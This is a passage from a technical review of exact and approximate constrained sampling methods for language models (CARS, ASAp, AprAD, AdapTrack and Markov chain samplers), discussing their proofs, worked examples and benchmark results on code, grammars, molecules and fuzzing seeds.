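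CARS can also skip the parser's check at some positions and stay exact, provided that every prefix it records is invalid. Skipping a check only causes more failures later. Parys and colleagues also prove that the expected amount of probability removed never increases from one attempt to the next. A user can therefore stop updating the tree once progress slows and continue sampling from it without losing exactness.

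### How many attempts CARS saves

Parys and colleagues tested CARS on Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion, sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. They compared it with ordinary rejection, adaptive rejection and a reduced version of CARS that records only invalid first tokens. In one group of tasks, the models wrote test files for software that reads JSON, XML or SQL scripts, with a limit of 2,000 attempts. In another, they generated new molecules of a given chemical class, written as strings in a standard notation. The table shows how many attempts the 8-billion-parameter Llama needed for 100 valid outputs. For the test files, these results are from prompts that did not include the grammar.

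| Output | Ordinary rejection | Adaptive rejection | First token only | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 601 | 130 |
| XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 893 | 440 |
| SQL test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,004 |
| Acrylate molecules | about 2,100 (extrapolated) | 871 | about 2,100 (extrapolated) | 277 |
| Isocyanate molecules | 139 | 132 | 154 | 132 |

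For JSON, CARS raised the success rate from below 5% to an average of 77%. The rate for SQL files was still only about 10%. CARS made little difference for isocyanates because most unconstrained outputs were already valid.

CARS's advantage over adaptive rejection comes from the size of the vocabulary. In one program-writing task, Llama gave 27.7% of its first-token probability to the start of a command that wasn't allowed there. CARS ruled out 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens with one query to the parser, whereas adaptive rejection would have needed a separate failure to rule out each one. Over 1,000 samples, CARS recorded about 764 million forbidden tokens at particular positions. It learned only 374 of these the way adaptive rejection does, from a rejected sample.

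The results were similar on other tasks. On 29 program-synthesis problems, CARS needed 16 times fewer model calls than adaptive rejection for bit-vector expressions and 4.5 times fewer for a mix of string and integer operations. On planning tasks, where the model had to write a sequence of permitted actions, 61% to 70% of CARS attempts were valid, depending on the model. With ordinary rejection, 38% and 41% of attempts were valid for the two Qwen models and less than 10% for Llama.

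CARS saves fewer attempts when the model already follows the rule. On text-to-SQL questions that required one query each, the smaller Llama averaged 2.06 attempts with ordinary rejection and 1.11 with CARS, while the larger one averaged 1.15 and 1.03. For acrylates, the larger Llama needed only 432 attempts with ordinary rejection, compared with 198 with CARS.

Adding the grammar to the prompt had mixed effects. With the smaller Llama, it reduced the CARS figure for XML from 440 to 215 but raised the JSON figure from 130 to 475. For SQL files, CARS with the grammar in the prompt failed to reach 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts, while the version that records only first tokens needed about 1,560. This is odd because CARS removes everything the first-token version removes, so it should accept at least as often. Chance is a possible but not very convincing explanation, and Parys and colleagues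 don't offer one.

In a small independent pilot, Özgü and colleagues ran CARS on their own bit-vector and text-to-SQL tasks. CARS still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts, though ordinary rejection sampling usually rejects a much larger share on strict grammars.

### Measured fidelity

Because CARS is provably exact, measuring its output distribution mainly checks the code and provides a reference point for approximate methods. Parys and colleagues took 100 outputs from each method on each task and estimated KL(R ‖ P), the divergence from the sampler to the free model. On text-to-SQL, the average divergence for CARS was 3.2 times lower than for masked decoding. It was also about half that of two approximate methods, a Markov chain method with ten steps and a sequential Monte Carlo method with ten parallel partial outputs. On molecules, the divergence for CARS was lower than for these two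 methods by factors of 1.5 and 1.8.

The direction of these results is expected, but the ratios don't show how much closer CARS is to the target. Even a perfect sampler with unlimited samples would score −log Z on this measure, so only the differences between scores indicate distance from the target. Parys and colleagues instead attribute the non-zero scores of exact methods to estimation from a finite sample.

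The small sample is also a problem. If all 100 outputs are different, the estimate is the average of −log P(w) minus log 100. A sampler that kept repeating one likely output could then score better than an exact sampler with varied outputs. The proof is much stronger evidence than these measurements that CARS is faithful.

### When no valid output turns up

CARS returns nothing until the model produces a valid output without being forced to. Parys and colleagues originally required every SQL test file to contain a command that sets a timeout. Models rarely write this command unprompted, and the prompt contained no relevant example. Ordinary rejection sampling produced no valid file in 2,000 attempts. CARS accepted fewer than 0.1% of its samples and never came close to producing 100 valid files.

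The tree helps little when failed attempts don't share a prefix. Suppose the rule requires a particular token in position 20, and the model gives that token a probability of one in a million whatever came before. A failed attempt removes nearly all the probability that follows its first 19 tokens. But the next attempt usually begins differently in free text, and its chance of success is then still about one in a million. Masked decoding would insert the token on the first attempt. It would also sample the target distribution exactly if this were the only constraint and the model never stopped before position 20, because every valid output would have the same product of allowed masses.

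We also can't tell from a run of failures how long the wait will be, because the stored value r₀ is an upper limit on Z and nothing in the tree sets a lower limit. After 2,000 failed attempts with ordinary rejection, we can be 95% confident that Z is below 0.15%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

For such cases, Parys and colleagues recommend an approximate method. A program that must always return an output could also make up to n attempts at ordinary rejection sampling, then switch to masked decoding if they all fail. It would sample from the masked distribution with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ and from the target distribution otherwise. If Z is 0.001 and n is 100, about 90% of the outputs would come from masked decoding and carry any skew it introduces.

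## How does grammar-aligned decoding learn from its earlier samples?

Masked decoding returns a valid output on every attempt, and each attempt also produces some of the information needed to correct the skew from masking. The sampler can measure how much probability the mask removes at each step, but only after it has chosen the earlier tokens. Park and colleagues save this information for the next sample.

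Grammar-aligned decoding is the problem of sampling outputs that all belong to the grammar and follow the target distribution Q. Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), an algorithm for this problem, starts as masked decoding and approaches Q as samples accumulate. It can handle any constraint that a program can check from left to right, although the original experiments covered only grammars.

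### The algorithm

For each prefix x, ASAp has an estimate ĉ(x) of the expected future validity c(x). If no earlier sample begins with x, the estimate is 1 when x is a valid prefix and 0 when it isn't, as in masked decoding. Once a sample has passed through x, ASAp replaces this with a calculated value. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a complete output, choosing each token t with probability proportional to P(t | x) × ĉ(xt). Save the model's next-token probabilities and the parser's list of forbidden tokens at every step.
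2. Go back through the output from the last step to the first. At each prefix x, set ĉ(xt) to 0 for every forbidden token t, then set ĉ(x) to the sum of P(t | x) × ĉ(xt) over all tokens.
3. Use the revised estimates for the next draw.

The update works backwards from the end of the output because the estimate for a prefix depends on the estimates for longer prefixes. A loss of valid probability at the end can therefore lower the estimate for the first token in a single pass. The update needs no further calls to the model, which has already computed all the probabilities involved.

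CARS uses the same recursion, but unlike ASAp, it doesn't apply the mask at prefixes that no earlier attempt has reached.

### One draw of 00000

In the five-bit example, the first draw is ordinary masked decoding, so it produces 00000 half the time. If it does, the backward pass gives the following estimates:

| Prefix | Calculation | New estimate (previously 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 | 1/2 |
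| 000 | 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 0 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 0 | 1/16 |
| (empty) | 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1 | 17/32 |

These are the true values of c. The probability that the next draw starts with 0 is (1/2 × 1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17, and every draw from then on follows the target exactly.

If the first draw starts with 1, ASAp learns nothing, because the mask forbids no tokens after a 1 and every estimate along the path stays at 1. The next draw again starts with 0 half the time. The first 00000 takes two draws on average. In 100 draws, ASAp produces 00000 about 6.8 times on average, compared with 5.9 times under the target and 50 times under masked decoding.

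Even when 20 bits follow the first, a single draw of the all-zero string is enough to reduce that string's probability from 1/2 to about one in a million, because the backward pass halves the estimate 20 times.

ASAp needs more rounds with Mixtral than with the coin because Mixtral also assigns a low probability to stopping after a 0. Eight of the valid strings start with 1 and end in 0, and ASAp has to draw each of them before it can correct for the forced stop. Park and colleagues plot the first 75 rounds of this test, in which ASAp quickly converged to the right distribution while masked decoding didn't improve.

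### The two theorems

Park and colleagues first prove that ĉ(x) is never smaller than c(x). For a valid prefix that no sample has reached, the estimate is 1, which no probability can exceed. For any other valid prefix, ĉ(x) is an average of the estimates for prefixes one token longer, weighted by the model's probabilities, and c(x) is the same weighted average of the true values. So if none of the longer prefixes' estimates is too low, ĉ(x) can't be too low either. The proof applies this step from the longest prefixes back to the empty one.

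The other theorem is that ĉ(x) converges to c(x) for every valid prefix x as the number of samples grows, provided that the unconstrained model eventually ends its text with probability 1. The proof starts from a formula for the error ĉ(x) − c(x), which equals the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, enters a valid prefix that no sample has reached and later ends in an invalid output.

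Because the model always finishes, some finite set of complete outputs holds all but a tiny share ε of its probability. Suppose ASAp has drawn every valid output in this set and has followed each invalid one as far as it was valid. An unconstrained continuation then leaves the explored paths with probability below ε, so the error is also below ε. ASAp eventually draws all of these paths because each one's chance of being drawn in any round stays above a fixed positive number. This follows from the first theorem, since an estimate that never falls below the true value can't rule out a valid path.

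Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, and it can be slow because the fixed positive number can be extremely small. The early outputs are still skewed. The first always comes from masked decoding, and the first 100 aren't a sample of 100 from Q. The outputs also aren't independent, since each one changes the distribution of the next, so the usual formulas for the error of an average don't apply.

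A user can at least bound the acceptance rate, Z, which is no larger than the estimate for the empty prefix and no smaller than the total probability of the different outputs drawn so far. If these two bounds are close, the algorithm has little left to learn. For long programs, the lower bound will usually be too close to zero to be of much use.

### What happens before convergence

The distribution of the next draw has a simple form. Write ĉ₀ for the estimate for the empty prefix, and L′(w) for the product of the allowed masses at those steps of w where the prefix so far is new to ASAp. The estimates in between cancel, and ASAp draws w with probability

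P(w) / (ĉ₀ × L′(w))

Before the first draw, ĉ₀ is 1 and L′ equals L, which gives the formula for masked decoding. For an output that ASAp has already drawn, L′ is 1, so these outputs have the correct odds relative to one another. But a new output is favored over them by a factor of 1/L′, because ASAp hasn't yet recorded how much probability the mask removes along its path.

This can make ASAp temporarily worse than masked decoding. Suppose a model starts with A or B with equal probability, the grammar requires x next, and the model gives x a probability of 1/10 after either token. Because the allowed mass is the same after A and B, masked decoding is exact and produces Ax and Bx half the time each. Once ASAp has drawn Ax, it lowers its estimate for A to 1/10 but leaves B at 1, so the next draw is Bx with probability 10/11. The odds become even again only after ASAp draws Bx. With thousands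 of such branches, ASAp could favour outputs it hasn't yet drawn for thousands of samples.

ASAp also stores each estimate under an exact prefix, so it can't apply that estimate to similar prefixes. If ten free bits are added before the five-bit pattern, the model can reach the pattern through 1,024 different prefixes, and ASAp has to draw 00000 after each of them separately. The table shows approximately how often the next output would end in 00000 after 2,000 draws. The target is 5.9% in every row, and masked decoding gives 50%.

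| Free bits in front | Prefixes to correct | Ending in 00000 after 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 25% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 50% |

Programs and long records are more like the last row. If two programs use different variable names in the first line, their shared prefix ends there, even if the grammar allows the same continuations for both.

The estimates also apply to only one prompt, since P depends on the prompt. A service that receives a different question each time and returns one answer would use only the first round of ASAp, which is masked decoding. The method makes more sense for drawing many outputs from one prompt, such as test cases for a program.

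Melcer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about speed. They describe ASAp as a version of sampling without replacement that rejects each invalid output and removes it from later draws. This works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid output. If that probability is spread over many errors, whose number can grow exponentially with length, the sampler has to find each one separately and performs much like ordinary rejection sampling.

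### Distance from the target on real tasks

Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on the same 36 problems they used to measure the skew from masking. In 15 string problems, the model had to write a small program that fits given examples, such as turning "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.". In 15 bit-vector problems, it had to find an expression over four-bit numbers that satisfies a logical formula. In the other 6, it had to write the grammatical structure of an English sentence as nested brackets. Each prompt contained three solved examples for the first two kinds of problem and eight for the third. ASAp and masking each drew 2,000 samples per problem at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens.

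The table compares the squared gaps between each method's expected output probability and the target value. The masked figures are repeated from earlier. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap.

| Task | Sum of squared gaps, masked | Sum, ASAp | Typical gap, masked | Typical gap, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String problems | 2.259 | 1.242 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Bit-vector problems | 1.852 | 0.802 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
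| Parsing | 0.109 | 0.159 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

ASAp reduced the squared error by 45% on the string problems and 57% on the bit-vector problems, but a typical gap of 0.23 or 0.29 after 2,000 samples is still large. These figures somewhat understate how well ASAp does in later samples, because they average over all the samples, including early ones that were close to masked decoding. Results on the parsing problems got slightly worse. With only six problems, this could be chance, but it would also be expected if masking was nearly right and ASAp was still exploring.

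Park and colleagues estimated the target values from the model's probabilities for the outputs they had observed, so the estimates could be wrong wherever the model spreads its probability over many valid outputs that neither method drew.

To track progress, "Grammar-Aligned Decoding" estimates the KL divergence from the sampler to the free model in a sliding window of 500 samples, comparing how often each output occurs in the window with the probability the model gives it. The value plotted at sample 800 covers samples 800 to 1,300. As shown earlier, this divergence differs from the divergence to the target by −log Z, which is the same for both methods. In the Mixtral test, however, the paper reports that ASAp's divergence falls to zero instead of −log Z, so the model's probabilities were presumably rescaled over the observed outputs.

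A method can have a lower divergence even when its expectation is far from the target. On initials-small, a string problem about producing a person's initials, both methods stayed far from the target expectation, yet masked decoding had the lower divergence. Park and colleagues explain that masking happened to favour the most likely output. As with the sampler that always prints 11111, a low divergence in this direction doesn't mean that the sampler covers the rest of the distribution.

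Park and colleagues also tested whether training a model on the task makes the correction unnecessary. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on bit-vector problems and on parsing, then ran both methods on two bit-vector and four parsing problems held out from training. On the bit-vector problems, the squared gaps summed to 0.677 for masking and 0.051 for ASAp. On parsing, they summed to 0.278 for masking and 0.201 for ASAp. Fine-tuning didn't noticeably change how fast ASAp converged.

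The bit-vector result is surprising because masking should do little to distort the output of a model that has learned the grammar, but the typical gap for masking is 0.58. Masking can't shift the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by more than 1 − Z, the share of free outputs that break the grammar. If the estimates are right, the fine-tuned model must therefore have broken the grammar in more than half its free outputs on at least one of the two problems. The training may not have taught the model the grammar well.

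### Correct programs

For the string and bit-vector problems, Park and colleagues also counted how many of the 2,000 samples were correct. The two methods solved nearly the same problems, though one string problem was solved only by ASAp, in 3 samples. The number of correct samples often differed greatly between them.

| Problem | Correct samples, masked | Correct samples, ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| String: name-combine-4-long | 12 | 1,588 |
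| String: firstname | 1,997 | 1,960 |
| String: lastname | 1,526 | 285 |
| String: initials-small | 363 | 69 |
| Bit-vector: find_inv_eq_bvlshr0 | 228 | 635 |
| Bit-vector: find_inv_bvule_bvurem1 | 227 | 143 |

On the bit-vector problems, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often, by the geometric mean. For string problems that both methods solved, Park and colleagues report 73% fewer correct samples with ASAp, but their table doesn't support this figure. ASAp has fewer correct samples on eight of the twelve such problems in the table, but the geometric mean reduction is only about 14%. That mean depends heavily on name-combine-4-long, where ASAp's count is 132 times higher. Without that problem, the reduction is about 45%.

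Park and colleagues conclude that ASAp has no strong effect on solving the tasks, but that it finds correct programs more often where it clearly converges. On name-combine-4-long, for example, ASAp converged quickly to the target distribution, and most of its samples were correct. The model evidently gave the correct program a higher probability than the alternatives, which masking had obscured.

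The drop on initials-small is harder to interpret. ASAp was still far from the target after 2,000 samples, so we can't infer from its 69 correct programs how many an exact sampler would have found. Masking may have happened to favour a correct program, or ASAp may have moved away from that program after drawing it, because unexplored alternatives still had estimates of 1.

### Attempts to speed it up

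Park and colleagues name slow convergence as the main limitation. On some problems, the divergence had barely fallen after 2,000 samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) goes further and calls the algorithm inefficient in practice because it can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that the estimates are accurate only if the stored samples cover the valid programs well.

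Park and colleagues suggested choosing the samples more cleverly, for instance with beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial outputs side by side. *Improving Grammar Constraints Generation Alignment by Sampling Highly Probable Playouts* (Susini and Cazenave, 2026) takes a similar approach, keeping ASAp's backward update but replacing the random draws with a search. At each step, the search picks the most probable prefix it hasn't yet expanded, adds all its valid one-token extensions to the list of candidates, and completes the prefix by always taking the most likely token. The completed output is then used to update the estimates.

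In the five-bit example, this search finds the all-zero string in at most three steps, because it expands the empty prefix first and the prefixes 0 and 1 soon after. ASAp has a one-in-eight chance of missing that string in three draws. The search also skips completions that would repeat an earlier output.

Susini and Cazenave ran their method on the same 36 problems with Mistral-7B and 2,000 generations each. On almost every problem, it improved faster than ASAp and ended at a lower divergence. They observed that ASAp's samples become more probable under the model as it converges, while their method's samples become less probable. They suspect this explains ASAp's slowdown. Once ASAp has corrected the common outputs, it mostly draws them again and rarely finds anything informative.

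The comparison doesn't count the extra samples the search needs. ASAp's draws are also the outputs the user wants, whereas the search's outputs only improve the estimates. Susini and Cazenave had to draw an additional random sample at every step to measure the learned distribution, and a user would have to do the same to get usable outputs. A search that needs half as many generations to learn might therefore save no generations overall.

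The search also has to visit each prefix to correct its estimate, so it has the same problem with a million separate prefixes. Susini and Cazenave report that the search fails to converge on the problems where ASAp fails. They suggest that such methods are poorly suited to constraints that the model tends to break late in the output, because there are then too many different errors to record one by one.

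## Can a sampler go back and revise its output instead?

ASAp can't correct its first output. Other methods correct the skew within a single output by deleting part of the text and generating it again. Approximately Aligned Decoding backs up when the model draws a forbidden token, and AdapTrack can back up whenever the mask removes some probability. A Markov chain sampler first finishes a valid output, then repeatedly tries to rewrite part of it.

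### Backing up after an error

Masked decoding is a mild form of backtracking. As Melcer and colleagues point out, it gives the same result as letting the model draw a forbidden token, deleting that token and drawing again. In their experiments, ASAp restarts from the beginning after each error, which preserves the model's odds but can take many attempts. Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD) uses a rule from speculative decoding to choose how far to backtrack between one token and a full restart.

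In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a large model then computes probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. The sampler goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/s), where p and s are the probabilities that the large and small models assign to a token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p > s, with probability proportional to p − s. The finished text has exactly the large model's distribution.

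AprAD needs no small model. Its draft is the text generated up to and including a new error, sampled from the model's distribution with previously known errors removed. In place of the large model's distribution, it uses the same distribution with the new error removed too. Removing one error usually changes the probabilities of early tokens very little, so the rule keeps most of the text. The forbidden token now has probability zero, so the rule always rejects it if it hasn't already rejected an earlier token.

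Suppose the two-token model writes A or B with equal probability and AA is banned. Removing AA lowers the probability of a first A from 1/2 to 1/3. If the model writes AA, AprAD therefore keeps the first A with probability 2/3 and replaces the second with B. Otherwise it changes the first token to B and samples the second from the model. AprAD produces AB with probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, or about 42%, compared with a target of 33% and 50% under masked decoding.

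The benefit is much larger if the model writes B after A only once in 10,000 times. Masking then produces AB about 5,000 times too often, but AprAD produces it about 1.5 times too often, because it nearly always discards the first A.

AprAD isn't exact because it applies the rule only after drawing an error. In the first example, AprAD never checks a draft of AB, although an exact sampler would have to reconsider that draft's first A too. Melcer and colleagues explain that to find out which error-free drafts need checking, the sampler would have to search all their possible continuations, which would cancel the efficiency gain.

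They measured this compromise in the simulation with three-token strings of A, B and C. The table adds AprAD and restarting to some of the earlier masked results. "Calls" is the number of model evaluations per token of finished output. The count exceeds 1 in some rows even for masking, because the simulated mask checks only one token ahead and can reach a dead end.

| Banned strings | KL, masked | KL, AprAD | KL, restarting | Calls, masked | Calls, AprAD | Calls, restarting |
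|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.0075 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 1.020 |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.3836 | 0.1540 | 0.0014 | 1.113 | 1.205 | 1.232 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.1771 | 0.0521 | 0.0000 | 1.670 | 2.142 | 3.644 |
| All except AAA and BAA | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.784 | 2.653 | 5.701 |

AprAD isn't always a good tradeoff. In the second row, it saves only about 2% of the calls that restarting needs and leaves 40% of the divergence that masking causes. It saves more than half the calls when only two strings are valid, but masking is already exact in that case.

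### Texts without a vowel, and code without invented names

The evidence for AprAD is stronger on longer outputs. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for lipograms, which are texts that avoid a given letter. They paired each of five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with a ban on each of the five vowels. Each text could have up to 200 tokens, and generation stopped after 2,000 model calls. Four AI researchers rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5. They also scored, from 1 to 3, whether the text followed the intent of the rule rather than merely dropping letters or swapping in lookalikes. Any text that contained the banned letter automatically got a 1 for intent.

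| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masked decoding | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| Restarting | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321.00 |

When the letter A was banned, masked decoding produced phrases like "investiging computionl modeles" and used Cyrillic letters that look like an A, while AprAD produced ordinary words. We can infer little about exact sampling from the low score for restarting, because most of those texts hit the call limit after a few words (one ended at "To create"). The gap of about one point in quality between AprAD and masking is rather uncertain, since each average covers only 25 texts and the scores vary widely.

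The other test used BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks. StarCoder2, an open-weight code model, wrote five programs per task, while a checker looked for names of functions and variables that don't exist. On the 233 tasks where the choice of method changed any output of the 15-billion-parameter model, 21.4% of programs passed the tests without a mask and 22.1% passed with one. AprAD reached 25.9% with 1.08 calls per token, and restarting reached 26.1% with 1.56. Over the whole benchmark, pass rates ranged only from 30.6% to 31.6%, because the model seldom used names that didn't exist.

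These results are from the 2024 version of the paper. Melcer and colleagues published a revised version at NeurIPS 2025, and they reach the same conclusion in its abstract, that AprAD performs comparably to methods without distortion while using much less computation.

### Backing up before an error

AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, keeps the same estimates ĉ as ASAp but updates them at every new token, when the parser lists which continuations the constraint forbids, instead of waiting for the model to draw a forbidden one. For each prefix, it also stores the token it chose next. If an update lowers the probability of a stored token from p to p′, AdapTrack keeps the token with probability p′/p and otherwise draws a different one. It repeats this check at every earlier position, so it can go back any number of tokens.

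In the PyTorch example, the ban on `matrix_rank` lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps `matrix` as the first token only about 0.9% of the time. Otherwise it picks another first token, most often the one that begins `linalg.matrix_rank`.

In the five-bit example, AdapTrack starts with 0 half the time. As it extends the string of zeros, the estimated probability of that first 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The probability of passing all four checks is 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 2/17. AdapTrack therefore returns 00000 with probability 1/2 × 2/17 = 1/17, which is the correct probability, even for its first output.

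Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack returns only valid outputs. They also give a proof that the outputs it explored during decoding have the same relative odds as under the model. This result must be limited to explored outputs because ĉ is still 1 for any branch that AdapTrack has never entered. Even with this limit, the proof seems to have a gap, because it treats each stored token as a fair draw from the current estimates. AdapTrack explores a prefix only if its stored tokens lead there, so the updates to its estimates depend on which tokens it has already drawn.

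A small example shows the effect. Suppose a model writes A or B with equal probability, and B is already a complete, valid output. After A, it writes 1 or 2 with equal probability. A2 always leads to a valid ending, while A1 does so only one time in ten. Following the algorithm by hand gives these probabilities for the first output:

| Output | Target | Masked decoding | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
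| Starts with A1 | 3.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Starts with A2 | 32.3% | 25.0% | 39.5% |
| B | 64.5% | 50.0% | 57.3% |

AdapTrack corrects A1 fully, but it gives too much of the freed probability to A1's nearest neighbour, A2. If the sampler writes A2 right away, it never detects the problem with A1, so it doesn't go back and revise the A. Reusing the estimates for later outputs should shrink this error, as in ASAp.

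### AdapTrack on code

Li and colleagues tested a code model on TensorFlow, a machine-learning library whose second version moved many old functions to names beginning with `compat.v1`. The model had to complete a call to each of 419 such functions without knowing the installed version, while the mask allowed only names that exist in that version. The table shows the share of exact matches when the mask enforces version 2. The greedy figures come from always taking the most likely token, and the others are the chance that at least one of three random samples is right.

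| Model | Greedy, masked | Greedy, AdapTrack | Three samples, masked | Three samples, AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 18.4% | 54.9% | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 11.0% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 56.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 10.3% | 45.4% | 21.5% | 50.9% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 21.2% | 60.9% | 38.4% | 68.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 361% comes from greedy decoding with DeepSeek Coder. Greedy decoding isn't sampling, so the results for three samples are better evidence of the skew, and in those AdapTrack roughly doubles the success rate. The test is also nearly ideal for AdapTrack, because the model's most probable name is forbidden and the right one begins differently.

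The gains are smaller on less artificial tasks. On 1,000 real files from GitHub that call the same functions, greedy accuracy rose from 30–36% with masking to 41–49% with AdapTrack. On TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems, the mask enforced correct types. The largest relative gains in greedy accuracy were from 64.2% to 69.2% on HumanEval and from 60.0% to 63.9% on MBPP. Two of the four models did better on MBPP without a mask, which Li and colleagues attribute to a type checker that rejects some correct programs.

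Li and colleagues also repeated the experiments of Park and colleagues with Mistral-7B, keeping the estimates from one output to the next. Compared with masking, AdapTrack lowered the divergence from the free model by 2.06 on string problems, 3.00 on parsing and 3.52 on the five-bit test, but by only 0.09 on bit-vector problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the mask removes similar shares of probability throughout the bit-vector problems, which would leave little skew to correct. That is hard to reconcile with the large gaps that Park and colleagues measured for masking on the same problems. The gain may instead be small because masking repeats a few likely outputs, which can keep its divergence low.

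In the TensorFlow test, AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking under version 1 and 60% more often under version 2. Letting it back up by at most two to eight tokens, depending on the setting, gave nearly all the benefit. But function names are short, and a mistake in the first line of a long program might require backing up much further.

### Rewriting a finished output

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Here, each state is a complete valid output. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses a rule for moving between outputs that makes the chain visit each one, in the long run, in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. The sampler runs the chain for a fixed number of steps and returns the last output.

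*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts the chain with an output generated under the mask. At each step, the sampler cuts the current output at a random point, keeps the text before the cut and regenerates the rest under the mask. It then either accepts the new output or keeps the old one. Every proposal is valid, so the sampler can return a valid output whenever it stops.

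The decision rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard MCMC method. Let g(w′ | w) be the probability that the sampler proposes w′ when the current output is w, and let a(w, w′) be the probability that it accepts. If the chain already follows the target distribution Q, it will continue to do so as long as moves from w to w′ are exactly as common as moves back:

Q(w) × g(w′ | w) × a(w, w′) = Q(w′) × g(w | w′) × a(w′, w)

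To accept as often as possible, we set the larger of the two acceptance probabilities to 1. Solving for the other gives

a(w, w′) = min(1, [P(w′) × g(w | w′)] / [P(w) × g(w′ | w)])

P can replace Q here because both target probabilities contain the same unknown Z, which cancels. The sampler therefore never has to compute Z or the expected future validity.

If every cut comes at the beginning, the proposal is a fresh masked output, so g(w′ | w) = M(w′) = P(w′)/L(w′), where L is the product of allowed masses. The acceptance probability then reduces to min(1, L(w′)/L(w)). The chain always accepts a move to an output that masking overproduces less than the current one, and usually rejects a move to one that masking overproduces much more.

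In the five-bit example, suppose the current output is 00000, where L is 1/16. Masked decoding proposes 10110 with probability 1/32. Since L is 1 for that string, the ratio is 16 and the chain always accepts the proposal. In the other direction, masked decoding proposes 00000 with probability 1/2, but the chain accepts it with probability 1/16, so the move back also has probability 1/32. Both strings have a target probability of 1/17, so under the target distribution the chain makes the two moves equally often.

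### Where to cut

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* tests three ways of choosing where to cut. "Restart" always cuts at the beginning, "Uniform" gives every position the same chance, and "Priority" favours positions where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

Calculating the chance that the chain is at 00000 after each step shows how much the choice matters. The target is 5.9%.

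| Steps | Restart | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 46.1% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 33.6% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 23.3% |

Uniform is slow because it has six places to cut 00000, and only the first allows the new string to begin with a 1. Any later cut keeps the leading 0 and produces 00000 again.

The paper proves that the chain converges to the target distribution if every output has some chance of a cut at the beginning. It also proves that the chain's total variation distance from the target never increases from one step to the next. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With an exact implementation, the sampler is therefore never further from the target than masked decoding by this measure, a guarantee that ASAp lacks.

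The proof doesn't establish how many steps the chain needs. For Restart, a standard result on chains with independent proposals limits the distance after k steps to (1 − Z/Lₘₐₓ)ᵏ, where Lₘₐₓ is the largest L of any valid output. If some valid output never loses probability to the mask, Lₘₐₓ is 1 and the limit becomes (1 − Z)ᵏ, which is the chance that k attempts at ordinary rejection sampling all fail. With an acceptance rate of 0.4%, the limit after ten steps is still 0.96, which barely constrains the distance.

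The limit is far better when all valid outputs contain the same unlikely text. That text lowers Z and every L by about the same factor, so the factor cancels. For example, with the timeout command that stalled CARS, the Markov chain only has to correct the remaining skew.

### Closer to the target, and better at finding code paths

The paper's experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and began with the problems of Park and colleagues. Each variant of the chain ran 100 times for between one and ten steps. The estimated KL divergence fell with more steps, with some random fluctuation. The geometric mean reductions after ten steps, across the bit-vector problems that the paper plots, were as follows.

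| Cut | Compared with masking | Compared with ten rounds of ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.11 times lower | 3.99 times lower |
| Priority | 2.42 times lower | 5.08 times lower |
| Restart | 5.07 times lower | 8.70 times lower |

The paper calls Restart's lead notable, since that variant keeps none of the current text when it makes a proposal. The five-bit example suggests that Restart leads because an early wrong choice can cause most of the skew. The comparison with ASAp is somewhat unfair, because ten rounds are very few for an algorithm that learns over thousands. Masking also uses much less computation than Restart, since a ten-step Restart chain generates eleven complete outputs and returns one.

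The practical test was fuzzing, in which a program mutates a set of starting files, called seeds, and feeds them to other software to look for bugs. Good seeds must be valid and varied. Each sampler generated 100 seeds for SQLite, a database engine, and 100 for libxml2, a library that reads XML. A fuzzer then ran on each set five times, for an hour each time. The test measured branch coverage, the share of the software's code branches that ran at least once.

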